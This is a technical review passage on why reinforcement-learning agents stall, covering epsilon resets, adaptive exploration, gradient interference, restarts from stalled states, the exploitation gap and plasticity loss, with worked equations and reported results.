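Wang and Vinel raise epsilon again during training in Lunar Lander, a simulation where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The agent loses 100 points for crashing and gains at least 100 for coming to rest on the ground. With a low epsilon, it soon learns to hover until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Hovering avoids the crash penalty, and the agent rarely experiences a good landing.

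The trigger is a counter that goes up by 1 whenever an episode runs out of time and halves whenever one ends earlier. When the counter reaches 10, epsilon returns to 1 and decays again.

Wang and Vinel trained agents for 10,000 episodes at two decay rates. Without resets, the agent with slower decay took just under 4,000 episodes to average 100 points, and the one with faster decay took more than 7,000. Neither reached an average of 200, which corresponds to a smooth landing in the right place. With resets, the agents reached averages as high as 200. The faster schedule triggered more resets, which suggests that the resets partly made up for the exploration lost to faster decay. But the paper shows individual training runs rather than averages over many seeds, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

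The reward drops steeply at every reset. Wang and Vinel attribute this to the random actions, since the greedy policy barely changes in so short a time.

The trigger is deliberately based on timeouts rather than reward, because a rule that reacted to every reward plateau would keep disrupting agents that are already nearly optimal. Counting timeouts works because a human already knows that the lander's problem is hovering. The same counter would be harmful in cart-pole, where reaching the time limit is a perfect score, and it would miss a lander that always touches down outside the flags.

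Raising epsilon all the way to 1 also has a drawback when the discovery lies far from the start. Suppose that the agent has to make 50 right moves with two actions, that any mistake ends the attempt, and that the greedy policy is right for the first 45 moves and wrong for the last five. The chance of success is

(1 − ε/2)^45 · (ε/2)^5

At an epsilon of 1, this probability is about one in a quadrillion, because the agent almost never reaches move 46. At 0.1 it is one in 32 million, and it peaks at one in 11 million when epsilon is 0.2. Resetting epsilon and then decaying it gradually takes it through the useful range, but no setting makes this discovery likely.

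### Adapting epsilon to what the agent believes

A schedule can also use the agent's own estimates instead of its returns. *ε-BMC* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) treats epsilon as a degree of distrust in the Q-values. The algorithm compares two predictions of future reward. One assumes that the agent will take the next action with the highest Q-value, and the other averages over all next actions, as if the Q-values gave no guidance on which to choose. Epsilon is the weight on the second prediction, and the algorithm updates it by Bayes' rule after every step.

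They tested the method on a small grid, cart-pole and a supply-chain problem, with 100 runs per setting, and compared it with constant epsilon values, two families of decay schedules and an earlier adaptive method. They measured the greedy policy separately so that random actions didn't distort the comparison. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in final performance, although it sometimes converged more slowly. No single family of fixed schedules worked well everywhere.

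This is good evidence that the method saves tuning, but the method can't help a stuck agent. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that if epsilon starts at 0.5 or below, it never rises, because the "observation" used in the update is itself a mixture of the two predictions. If the greedy prediction is 10, the uniform one is 6 and epsilon is 0.3, the observation is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. This is closer to 10 than to 6, so epsilon falls.

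Both predictions include the same latest reward, so it cancels out when they are compared. The result depends on how far apart the Q-values are, relative to the usual variation in returns. A confident agent therefore lowers epsilon whether it is right or wrong.

Che and McInerney use uncertainty more directly to recommend new films. Their method starts with a rough probability distribution over how much different users will like each film. It predicts how much random recommendations would reduce this uncertainty, and chooses the exploration rates that minimise expected regret over the remaining time. It recalculates these rates after each batch of users, so exploration can rise if learning is slower than expected.

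The simulations covered 1,000 problems per setting, using MovieLens and Netflix ratings. A common shortcut is to recommend films at random to the first batch of users and act greedily afterwards. With 5 films and 500 MovieLens users, this shortcut had an average regret of 0.139 when the first batch contained about 50 users, but 0.292 when it contained about 10. The adaptive method's regret was 0.131 with the larger batch and 0.164 with the smaller one.

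It didn't always win, though. With 15 films and 5,000 Netflix users arriving in growing batches, its regret was 0.157, compared with 0.104 for a theoretical rule. That rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers picked its best constant for each problem afterwards. The gap shows how much it would help to know that constant in advance.

This method accounts for gaps in knowledge that the reward curve doesn't show, because it tracks uncertainty about each film and learns only from randomly chosen recommendations. But each recommendation is a single decision with an immediate rating. The tests include nothing like a sequence of five moves rewarded only at the end, and tracking uncertainty is much harder with a deep Q-network.

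### When more random actions don't help

A plateau at a poor policy doesn't prove that epsilon was too low. In two related studies, researchers trained deep Q-networks to control a genetic algorithm, a search method that improves candidate solutions through random changes and recombination. The task, called OneMax, is to find a hidden string of bits given only the number of correct bits in each candidate. At each step the agent picks a population size, which determines how many new candidates the algorithm tries. The reward is the increase in correct bits minus the number of candidates evaluated.

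OneMax is useful here because theorists have derived a good policy for it and researchers have computed a nearly optimal one. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents often found decent policies early, then got worse and stagnated. They ended up choosing the smallest population size, 1, almost everywhere.

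Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the agent explored too little, so for strings of 100 bits they tried constant epsilons of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They tested the current policy every 2,000 steps and counted how often it came close to the theoretical policy. With the original reward, it came close in at most 10 percent of the tests, whichever epsilon they used.

Subtracting a constant from every reward worked much better. The idea is that lower rewards make the network's initial estimates too optimistic. The estimate for each action the agent tries then falls, so untried actions look better and the agent tries them too. With the best constant for each string length, about 90 percent or more of the tested policies came close to the theoretical one for strings of up to 200 bits, and about half as many did for 300 bits.

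The follow-up study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, found another remedy, which is to raise the discount factor from 0.99 to 1 and leave epsilon at 0.2. At 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps away have little effect, but a 100-bit episode lasts about 150 steps even under the theoretical policy. A discount factor of 1 removes this limit. The table gives the average number of evaluations per bit for the best policies found, where lower is better. "Shifted" means the researchers subtracted a constant, set automatically from early rewards.

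| Reward | Discount factor | 100 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 6.44 | 8.62 |
| Original | 1 | 5.50 | 6.03 |
| Shifted | 0.99 | 5.44 | 5.99 |
| Shifted | 1 | 5.63 | 6.28 |
| Theoretical policy | – | 5.93 | 6.30 |
| Nearly optimal policy | – | 5.31 | 5.75 |

Either change alone was enough to beat the theoretical policy, although learning was steadier with the shifted reward. Using both was worse than using one.

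A simple example shows how both remedies could work without any extra exploration. If one bit is missing, a small population that uses 1 evaluation per step and has a 1 percent chance of finding the bit at each step needs 100 evaluations on average. A large population that uses 16 per step and has a 20 percent chance needs only 80. But if the reward at each step is minus the number of evaluations and the discount factor is 0.99, the expected returns are about −50 and −77, so the small population looks better. Subtracting 3 from the reward at each step changes the returns to about −201 and −91, so the large population looks better. A discount factor of 1 also restores the right order.

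If something like this happened in OneMax, the agent was settling on a policy that really was better under its discounted reward, and more random actions could only have confirmed the choice. That would also explain why further training made the policies worse. The state is only the number of correct bits, and for 100 bits there are seven population sizes, so the agent has about 700 combinations to learn. At an epsilon of 0.2, a run of 500,000 steps includes about 100,000 random actions, or roughly 140 per combination, though unevenly spread, so a simple shortage of tries is an unlikely explanation.

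Nguyen and colleagues found that policies varied more during training with the shifted reward, which fits their explanation based on exploration. But subtracting a constant from the reward changes both how the agent explores and which policy it prefers, so the method's success can't show which of the two caused the plateau.

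## Can learning one part of a task stall progress on the rest?

An agent's neural network can hold it back, as can too little exploration or an unsuitable reward. One set of weights produces the outputs for every state, so an update that improves the policy in one part of a task can make it worse in another. Researchers call this interference. It can keep the reward flat for a long time, and learning may then resume without any change to the settings.

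### Two contexts and one shared weight

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a tiny task mathematically. At each step the agent sees one of two contexts, each equally often, and picks one of two actions. Choosing action 1 in context 1 or action 2 in context 2 earns 1 point, and the other choices earn nothing.

The agent has no Q-values. It uses a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. J1 is the probability of the right action in context 1, and J2 is the same for context 2. Three weights determine both:

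J1 = σ(θ1 + θ3)
J2 = σ(θ2 − θ3)

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. θ1 affects only context 1 and θ2 only context 2, but both contexts share θ3, a general preference for action 1. Raising θ3 helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2.

The gradients, which give the direction in which to move the three weights, are

∇J1 = J1(1 − J1) · (1, 0, 1)
∇J2 = J2(1 − J2) · (0, 1, −1)

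The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures interference. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here the dot product of the two vectors is −1 and each has length √2, so the cosine is −1/2. The contexts' gradients therefore partly oppose each other, however much the agent has learned.

Training follows the sum of the two gradients. The rate at which J1 changes is the dot product of ∇J1 with that sum:

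rate of J1 = 2·J1²(1 − J1)² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

The first term is what the agent gains from practising context 1, and the second is what it loses by learning context 2. The formula for the rate of J2 is the same, with J1 and J2 swapped.

Suppose the probabilities J1 and J2 are 0.1 and 0.3. J2 then rises at a rate of 0.069, while J1 falls at a rate of 0.003. J1 keeps falling until J2 reaches 0.85, by which point J1 is about 0.07. Schaul and colleagues call this winner-take-all learning. When both probabilities are close to zero, it happens whenever one is more than twice the other, which covers about 59 percent of starting points if every direction away from (0, 0) is equally likely.

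Both rates are zero at the four corners, where J1 and J2 are each 0 or 1. The corner (1, 1) is the best policy. At (0, 1) and (1, 0), the agent takes the same action in both contexts and earns half the maximum reward. These two corners are saddle points, so training moves toward them along some directions and away from them along others.

Training can pass close to a saddle point and slow down dramatically. On the line J2 = 1 − J1, which connects the two saddle points, the average reward is exactly half the maximum. Total progress there, v, is the sum of the two rates:

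v = 2·J1²(1 − J1)²

This rate is 0.125 when J1 is 0.5, but about 0.0002 when J1 is 0.01, which is about 640 times slower. True plateaus, where learning slows down and then speeds up again, occur only on the outer parts of the line, where J1 is below about 0.37 or above about 0.63.

The lower interference pushes J1, the longer J1 takes to recover. Once the agent has fully learned context 2, J1 takes about 54 units of training time to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, but about 506 units from 0.001. For most of that time, the reward curve is flat at half the maximum. Someone who stopped training there would conclude that the agent had finished learning, although it would eventually have found the perfect policy.

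In simulations that started with low performance, about 20 percent of runs crossed a stretch where v was 0.00001 or less. A v of 0.0001 already makes learning about ten times slower than in a run that learns both contexts at the same pace. With eight contexts, the agent typically learned about three of them and then learned the rest one at a time, with each plateau much longer than the last.

### Would more random actions end the plateau?

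The plateau comes from combining shared weights with data that the agent collects using its own policy. Deleting θ3 removes the sharing. J1 then changes at the rate J1²(1 − J1)², which is never negative, so learning context 2 no longer lowers J1. The saddle points remain, and v on the line between them is unchanged, but the agent only gets near one if it starts out much better at one context than the other. Plateaus are therefore rare with separate weights, but they can still occur.

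The plateau also depends on the agent learning from actions its current policy chooses. In this example the agent learns only from actions that earn a reward. If J1 is 0.01, it takes the right action in context 1 once in 100 tries, so it has very little to learn from. If it chose actions uniformly at random during training, it would take the right one half the time. The contexts would still interfere, with a cosine of −1/2, but the saddle points and the plateau would disappear. Schaul and colleagues note that even 10 percent random data keeps the learning signal for a context from vanishing when its success rate is zero.

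The example suggests that lowering epsilon could lengthen such a plateau, but Schaul and colleagues did not test a decay schedule. The table shows their update rule applied to an agent with J1 = 0.01 and J2 = 0.99, with a fraction epsilon of its choices replaced by random ones.

| Epsilon | How often it tries the right action in context 1 | Speed at which J1 rises, compared with epsilon 0 |
|---|---|---|
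| 1 | 50% | about 100 times |
| 0.1 | 5.9% | 11 times |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 2 times |
| 0 | 1% | 1 |

An agent that hasn't learned context 1 by the time epsilon reaches a low floor could therefore stay on the plateau far longer than one that still explores. The effect may be weaker in a deep Q-network, which also learns from actions that earn nothing and keeps older, more random experience in its replay buffer. In a long task, random actions can also stop the agent from reaching the part it still has to learn, as in the corridor where one mistake was fatal.

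Random actions don't always restart stalled progress, either. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses between two branches, S and E. In both, it then has to reproduce the values of two out of three features, but its network can store only two directions, so at least two of the features have to overlap.

In branch S, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so an agent that mostly chooses S does best by letting them share a direction. In branch E they sometimes occur together, and the agent then confuses them. In one setting, it earns 0 points in S and −0.5 in E, so it avoids E. Refitting the same network to E would raise its score there to 0.5, but the agent's training data contain too little of E for this to happen.

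Making the agent choose E more often helps surprisingly little. Even if it chooses E up to about 38 percent of the time, the best fit to its data still merges features 1 and 2, so E still looks worse. With two branches, an epsilon-greedy agent that prefers S chooses E with probability ε/2, so even ε = 0.75 would leave it preferring S.

Shi and colleagues also tested neural networks trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. With very small networks, all 100 runs that started with a preference for E ended up favouring E, but only 4 of the 100 that started with a preference for S did. With higher-capacity networks, every run ended up favouring E.

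### Restarting an agent where it stalled

Schaul and colleagues suspected that interference also causes plateaus in Atari games with many parts, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an explorer collects keys and avoids traps in a series of rooms. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. They trained Rainbow, a deep Q-network with several improvements, and added a reward for exploration. The agent quickly reached about 6,600 points and then stopped improving, although training went on for 200 million frames.

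The researchers then copied the network and started every episode of the copy at the position where the original had stalled. They called the copy the Memento agent. It had its own weights, so training it could not worsen the original's play in the earlier rooms. The copy reliably got further than the original, with a best score of 14,500.

In this game, neither doubling the training time nor doubling the network size reliably got the original agent past its plateau. Its replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point, so the agent had gone further at least occasionally. Fedus and colleagues conclude that it couldn't learn from this experience without getting worse at the earlier rooms.

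They repeated the experiment across the Atari games. To find a restart position automatically, they took an episode from the original agent's replay buffer and picked the moment when it first reached its highest score.

| Change | Median gain over the original |
|---|---|
| Rainbow copy, restarted from one position | 25% |
| Rainbow copy, restarted from several positions | 11.9% |
| Original Rainbow, trained for twice as long | 3.3% |
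| Rainbow with a doubled network | 7.4% |
| Copy of an ordinary deep Q-network, restarted from one position | 17% |

The restarted Rainbow copy improved on the original in 75 percent of the games. Most of the failures came from poor restart positions, such as ones the agent couldn't escape. The paper doesn't give a median gain for the doubled network.

Copies that started with fresh random weights did about as well as those with the old weights, slightly worse for Rainbow and slightly better for the ordinary deep Q-network. What the original had learned early in a game was therefore of little use later. Because the copies with the old weights also succeeded, plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, is unlikely to have been the main cause of the plateaus.

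Fedus and colleagues also measured interference directly. They divided four games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment and checked how its prediction errors changed in the others. In Pong, training on any segment generally reduced the errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others.

Interference also occurred in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, even though the game looks like a single task. Training on later segments hurt performance on earlier ones more than the other way around. In Qbert, learning mostly carried over between segments, but training on later segments made performance on the opening worse.

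The restarted copy made good progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout, but not in Pong or Qbert. The two kinds of evidence agree, but only for four games, which the researchers picked for this contrast.

### Was it interference or practice?

The restarted copy had separate weights, but it also spent all its time in a part of the game that the original rarely reached. That extra practice could have produced some or all of the gain.

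Doubling the original agent's training doesn't control for practice beyond the plateau, because the agent may spend most of the additional frames on parts of the game it already knows. The copy needed 5 million frames to match the median gain that the original made in an extra 200 million. If the original spent 2.5 percent of those frames (5 million) beyond its plateau, the two agents had the same amount of practice there.

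Luck could also add to the gain. The original scored no more points in that episode after the restart position, so it might do better on another try even without further training. Running the unchanged original from the same position would measure this effect.

Restarts can help greatly even without interference. In the earlier task of 50 right moves in a row, suppose the agent stores its policy in a table, so the moves can't interfere, and needs only one success to learn a move. If it starts one move from the goal, then two moves, and so on, it needs about two attempts per move. The whole task then takes about 100 attempts instead of about a quadrillion, and those 100 attempts take at most 2,550 steps on average.

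*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes an earlier result in which restarting from states along a single demonstration reduced the amount of exploration needed from exponential to quadratic.

Resets can also improve an agent that keeps a single network. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compares agents in tasks that never end, with and without a 0.1 percent chance of a reset at each step. Overall, the policies learned with resets were significantly better. In one task, where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the agent without resets stayed in a small region of the state space for a long time, and resets moved it out. In another task, with a simulated swimmer, resets helped mainly by keeping the agent close to its starting position.

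Shi and colleagues came closest to a test that separates the two explanations. They used a four-stage task in which an agent has to control the current stage well to reach the next. They continued training 20 small networks in two ways, with the same training budget. One version always started at the first stage, while the other temporarily started at all four stages equally often. They then tested both versions from the first stage.

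The version with mixed starts earned more in all 20 pairs, and its lead lasted after it went back to ordinary starts. A single network could therefore learn the later stages. The mixed-start version also improved when the researchers froze its observation encoder, so the improvement didn't depend on a better encoding.

Practice and interference are compatible explanations, though. When all the network's weights could change, mixed starts also reduced measured interference from 0.259 to 0.039. This fits the account by Schaul and colleagues, in which a plateau requires both shared weights and data that the agent collects with its own policy. The Atari restarts removed both, so they can't show whether removing just one would have been enough.

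Shi and colleagues also tried mixed starts in DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Success and return improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. They caution that gains on public tasks like this one don't prove that overlapping features were the cause.

A good score after a restart doesn't mean that one agent can play the whole game. In Montezuma's Revenge, one network had to reach the stalling point before another could continue from there. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) points out that skill from one set of starting states doesn't imply skill from another.

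*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) trains a single agent on a card game and aims to restart half of its episodes in the middle of a run. The agent's goal is to win from the beginning, but the paper acknowledges that its updates don't correct for the changed starting states, so better play after restarts isn't guaranteed to raise the win rate in full games.

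### Changing the network or the size of the updates

Another way to test for interference is to change the network instead of the starting states. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) replaces the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its input, with a bell-shaped one that responds only to a narrow range of inputs. An update for one game screen then barely changes the output for a very different one.

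They measured the cosine between the gradients for different training samples, much as Schaul and colleagues did for the two contexts. With a standard activation function, some of these cosines were clearly different from zero, but with the new one they stayed close to zero throughout training. Both an ordinary deep Q-network and Rainbow learned significantly better with the new function across ten Atari games, even when the replay buffer held a million steps.

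In four smaller tasks, Lan and colleagues shrank the replay buffer from 10,000 steps to as few as 32. Performance stayed high with the new activation function but dropped sharply with the others. This is good evidence that interference holds back agents in single games, and that a large buffer hides part of the problem. It is weaker evidence about plateaus, because a new activation function may improve learning in other ways, and we can't tell from a higher curve why the old one went flat.

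Plateaus can also occur when each round of updates changes the policy too much, given how noisy the data are. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, where they trained agents to move simulated robots with 512 different body shapes. Performance went flat because the policy kept jumping around a good solution without settling on it.

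When the researchers tightened the limit on these changes in a stalled agent, it immediately started improving again and eventually did as well as agents trained with the tighter limit from the start. When they loosened the limit in a good agent, its performance fell to the old plateau.

Collecting more data for each update also helped. In Kinetix, a varied set of two-dimensional physics tasks, the agent's performance plateaued after fewer than 10 billion steps with standard settings. With more than a million copies of the environment running in parallel, it kept improving for up to a trillion steps.

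Results on interference are also mixed for language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that training on an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on a hard one. But in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), mixing samples of all difficulties let a model solve a hard task. The theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the difference, because it predicts long plateaus only when the gaps in difficulty are large.

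If the parts of a task are known, the simplest check for interference is to plot progress on each part separately. Interference typically shows up as one part stalling while another improves, then catching up. When only the total reward is available, Schaul and colleagues suggest changing the network or training on data that depend less on the current policy. If the plateau then disappears, interference was probably involved.

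They also advise looking at individual runs, because averaging over seeds can hide the steps. In the two-context task, for example, every run might stay at half the maximum reward and then jump to the maximum. If ten runs jump at ten different times, their average climbs gradually and shows no long plateau.

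## Can reward stall although the agent has already produced better behaviour?

Like the stalled agent in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can do something well now and then without learning to do it reliably. More exploration may not help such an agent much, because it already has good experience and isn't learning from it.

### Comparing an agent with its own best episodes

Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a way to measure how much good experience goes unused. The exploitation gap is the difference between the best returns an agent has produced and the average return of its learned policy. Berseth takes a large gap as a sign that the network fails to learn from good experience, and a small gap as a sign that the agent needs better experience. The study estimates the "best returns" in three ways:

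- The best single episode is the highest return the agent has ever achieved.
- The best 5 percent ever is the average return of the top twentieth of all training episodes.
- The recent best 5 percent is the same average over recent episodes only, such as those in the replay buffer.

If an agent has played 2,000 episodes and its buffer holds the last 200, the average over the best 5 percent of all episodes covers 100 episodes, and the average over the best 5 percent of recent episodes covers 10. The recent average is the fairest test for a deep Q-network, because it can still train on those episodes but may have discarded older ones.

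Berseth trained deep Q-networks and PPO agents on tasks including Atari games, simplified versions of them called MinAtar, the survival game Craftax and several simulated robots. Each experiment used four seeds. Overall, the agents' best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy's average score stayed near zero although the agent regularly produced episodes that scored well. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, the best experience was almost no better than the policy.

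To combine games with different scoring, Berseth divides the gap by the distance between the best returns and an untrained policy:

normalised gap = (best − learned policy) / (best − untrained policy)

On Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to represent the full benchmark, the normalised gap was about 0.68, so the learned policies had covered only about a third of the distance from an untrained agent to their own best episodes. The deep Q-networks earned more than the PPO agents on average but had a larger gap to their recent best. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more.

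Adding RND, an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, raised average returns but raised the best returns more, so the gap widened. Larger networks also widened the gap. In the Atari games BattleZone and NameThisGame, it was much larger with the deeper ResNet-18 than with the usual network of three convolutional layers. In HalfCheetah, the gap grew as Berseth added layers, up to 256.

These comparisons measure the gap in points, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose a bonus raises the average return from 100 to 200 and the best 5 percent from 300 to 600. The gap doubles from 200 to 400, but the average return is still a third of the best 5 percent. This objection doesn't apply to HalfCheetah, because the deeper networks there did worse than the shallow one.

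### How much of the gap is luck?

Any agent whose returns vary will have some episodes that beat its average, even if it has nothing left to learn. If the returns follow a bell curve, the best 5 percent average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 500, that is about 2,030 points, or about twice the mean.

The gap can be even larger when a few episodes last much longer than the rest. Suppose a game gives 1 point per step and has a 1 percent chance of ending after each step, whatever the agent does. Every policy averages 100 points, so there is nothing to learn, but the best 5 percent of episodes average about 400.

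The best single episode is even more misleading, because its score keeps rising as the agent plays more. In this game it would average about 750 points after 1,000 episodes and 1,200 after 100,000. Berseth infers that the agents need better optimisation rather than more experience because the gaps in the study don't shrink with further training, but a gap that comes from luck wouldn't shrink either.

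Random actions are another source of luck. In the corridor where one mistake is fatal, an agent with a perfect greedy policy and an epsilon of 0.05 succeeds in 15 percent of episodes. The best 5 percent of its episodes are all successes, so their reward is nearly seven times the average.

Berseth also tested the learned policies without random variation in their actions, and the results differed by task. In MinAtar Breakout, the deterministic version of the deep Q-network came close to the best 5 percent of the behaviour the agent had ever produced. The network had learned most of the good behaviour, but random actions disrupted it. In HalfCheetah, the deterministic version of the PPO agent did poorly. Berseth suggests this was probably because it soon reached states unlike those in its training data.

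A small gap can also be misleading. In the HalfCheetah result, the noisy policy nearly matched its own best episodes, but the same policy performed badly without the noise.

Luck in the environment is harder to remove, so Berseth also used deterministic versions of MinAtar Breakout and Space Invaders. In a deterministic game, repeating the actions of the best episode reproduces its score, so the score is achievable. Tabular Q-learning that kept all its experience and chose only among actions it had tried would eventually match or beat that episode's discounted reward. A deep Q-network that falls far short is therefore missing something it could in principle have learned.

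In a plain-language summary of the study, Berseth reports that in Space Invaders the best episode was far better than even the deterministic version of the learned policy. This is the study's most convincing case, because neither a lucky game nor random actions can explain the difference. The limited replay buffer may still explain part of it, since the network may have had little time to train on its best episode.

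The deterministic check covers only two small games, so it is unclear how much of the gap is luck in Montezuma's Revenge, Craftax and the full Atari games. One could test this by saving the network that produced a top episode and running it for many more episodes without further training. If its average stayed high, the agent had the skill and later lost it, but if the average fell to the usual level, the top episode was probably luck.

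Another approach is to make an agent learn more from its good episodes and see whether it improves. *Self-Imitation Learning (2018)* trains an agent to reproduce its own past decisions that turned out well. This training improved PPO on simulated robots and made a simpler policy-gradient method competitive with leading exploration methods. The gains suggest the original agents had not learned all they could from their good episodes. They also fit the paper's hypothesis that learning from good experience leads to better exploration, since an agent that can repeat its best episode can explore from where that episode ended.

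### Adding a fresh network without changing the predictions

A network may fail to use good experience because it has lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrates this loss with fixed data, so exploration plays no part.

Researchers trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected game states and the returns that followed. They trained a separate network to predict these returns, one policy after another. When the network kept its weights from one policy to the next, it took longer and longer to reduce its errors. It learned to predict the returns for every policy when it started each time with new random weights.

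Resetting a stalled agent's weights is a less clear test than plasticity injection, because it erases what the agent has learned and suddenly changes its behaviour. The agent then visits different states, so a later rise in reward could come from better learning or new exploration. Plasticity injection avoids this sudden change.

The method divides the network into an encoder, which turns the game screen into a set of features, and a head, which turns the features into action values. In the Atari experiments, the encoder was the first three layers and the head was the last two. Injection has three steps:

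1. Freeze the old head, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Add a new head with random weights, and train it from then on.
3. Make an identical twin of the new head, freeze it, and subtract its output.

The network's prediction is then

Q(s, a) = old head (frozen) + new head (trained) − twin (frozen)

Suppose the old head gives a value of 60 for pushing left and 72 for pushing right, and the new head outputs 3 and −1. The twin outputs the same numbers as the new head, so the predictions are still 60 and 72. If training then raises the new head's output for pushing left to 20, the prediction becomes 60 + 20 − 3 = 77, and the greedy action switches from right to left.

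The number of trainable weights stays the same because the new head takes over from the old one. The encoder keeps learning. To diagnose a plateau, researchers can apply the injection to a saved copy of the agent and compare its training curve with the original's.

### Two plateaus with different causes

Nikishin and colleagues trained Double DQN, a deep Q-network variant designed to reduce overestimation of values, on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames with three seeds. They tried injection after 25, 50 and 100 million frames.

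In Phoenix, the agent had stopped improving, and injection doubled its final return. Injecting earlier also brought the improvement forward, which suggests that the agent had lost its plasticity by about 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, the original agent kept improving, but the injected one improved faster late in training.

In Assault, the agent levelled off near 2,800 points, and injection made no useful difference. Nikishin and colleagues then saw in a recording of a high-scoring player that the game changes at about that score. Until then, enemies appear only above the player's ship, so shooting upwards is enough. After that, they also come from the left and right, and the player has to shoot sideways. The agent had learned that sideways shots were irrelevant, so the researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of exploration.

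This explanation is plausible, but the researchers based it on watching the game. They could have tested it by raising epsilon once the agent reached 2,800 points, or by starting episodes from that point. If the agent still failed to learn to shoot sideways, the cause might be interference between the two stages of the game.

Injection clearly helped in 12 of the 57 games, helped a little in 18, made hardly any difference in 24 and did harm in 3. The researchers sorted the games by looking at the curves. To calculate the improvement in each game, they used the best result from the three injection times. This favours injection, because the best of three noisy scores is usually above their average.

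A higher score after injection doesn't prove that the agent had lost plasticity, and Nikishin and colleagues call lost plasticity only their best interpretation. The frozen heads still contribute to the predictions, so the network may be able to represent more than before, even though the number of trainable weights hasn't increased. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the gain came just from resetting the optimiser, which stores information about past gradients, because a reset without the new weights had little effect.

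If injection has no effect, the network may still have lost plasticity. Injection renews only the head, so it can leave a problem in the encoder unfixed. It also keeps the old predictions, which is a disadvantage if they have become very inaccurate.

Comparing these results with Berseth's suggests that unused experience often has a cause other than plasticity loss. Berseth found gaps in Montezuma's Revenge, BattleZone and NameThisGame, but injection made hardly any difference in these three games. However, the studies used different agents, and some of Berseth's gaps may be due to luck. The restart experiment had already suggested that plasticity loss was an unlikely cause in Montezuma's Revenge.

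### Is it plasticity or exploration that fades?

Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and covers about 50 remedies. Networks that have lost plasticity often have many inactive units, very large weights, or features that no longer distinguish states well. But the survey concludes that researchers have mostly found correlations and have rarely shown which of these problems causes the loss.

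General techniques often work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity. One example is layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Such techniques have several effects, so you can't tell from an improvement what the original problem was. Klein and colleagues also note that resetting weights may improve exploration as well as plasticity.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, examined this overlap in PPO agents that control robots. These agents draw each action from a bell curve centred on a preferred value. The curve's width, σ (sigma), plays a role similar to epsilon, since a larger σ makes actions more varied. Unlike epsilon, σ usually has no fixed schedule. The agent learns it together with the policy, and it can shrink too early.

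Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, as σ shrinks, the average size of the gradients grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the learning objective at least in proportion to 1/σ². In tests with a simulated robot arm, the measured relationships were close to these predictions. When curvature is high, an update of the same size can easily overshoot.

Slippery Ant is a common test for plasticity loss in which a four-legged robot has to keep walking while the friction of the floor changes every 2 million time steps. Ordinary PPO eventually collapses in this task. Combining a penalty on large weights with different optimiser settings prevents the collapse, so this combination appears to preserve plasticity.

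But the penalty also keeps σ from shrinking as much. When the researchers gave ordinary PPO the same sequence of σ values without the penalty, it did about as well as the penalised agent. The two also performed equally well when tested without random variation.

Continual backpropagation, another remedy, regularly replaces the least useful parts of a network with new random weights. In earlier tests with noisy actions, adding it to the weight penalty gave better results than the penalty alone, but in the tests without noise, the agents that used it earned 20 percent less reward.

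A further experiment changed σ directly. The researchers locked one joint of a simulated robot arm after training, so the agent had to find new ways to reach its targets. Agents adapted much better when the researchers first reset σ to its starting value and left the rest of the network unchanged. The advantage also held on a real robot arm.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why several remedies for plasticity loss work. This conclusion is too strong because the direct comparison covers only one task and one set of remedies. The mathematics also doesn't apply to deep Q-networks, where epsilon changes the training data but doesn't appear in the update formula. Still, the experiments show that an apparent loss of plasticity can be largely a loss of exploration.

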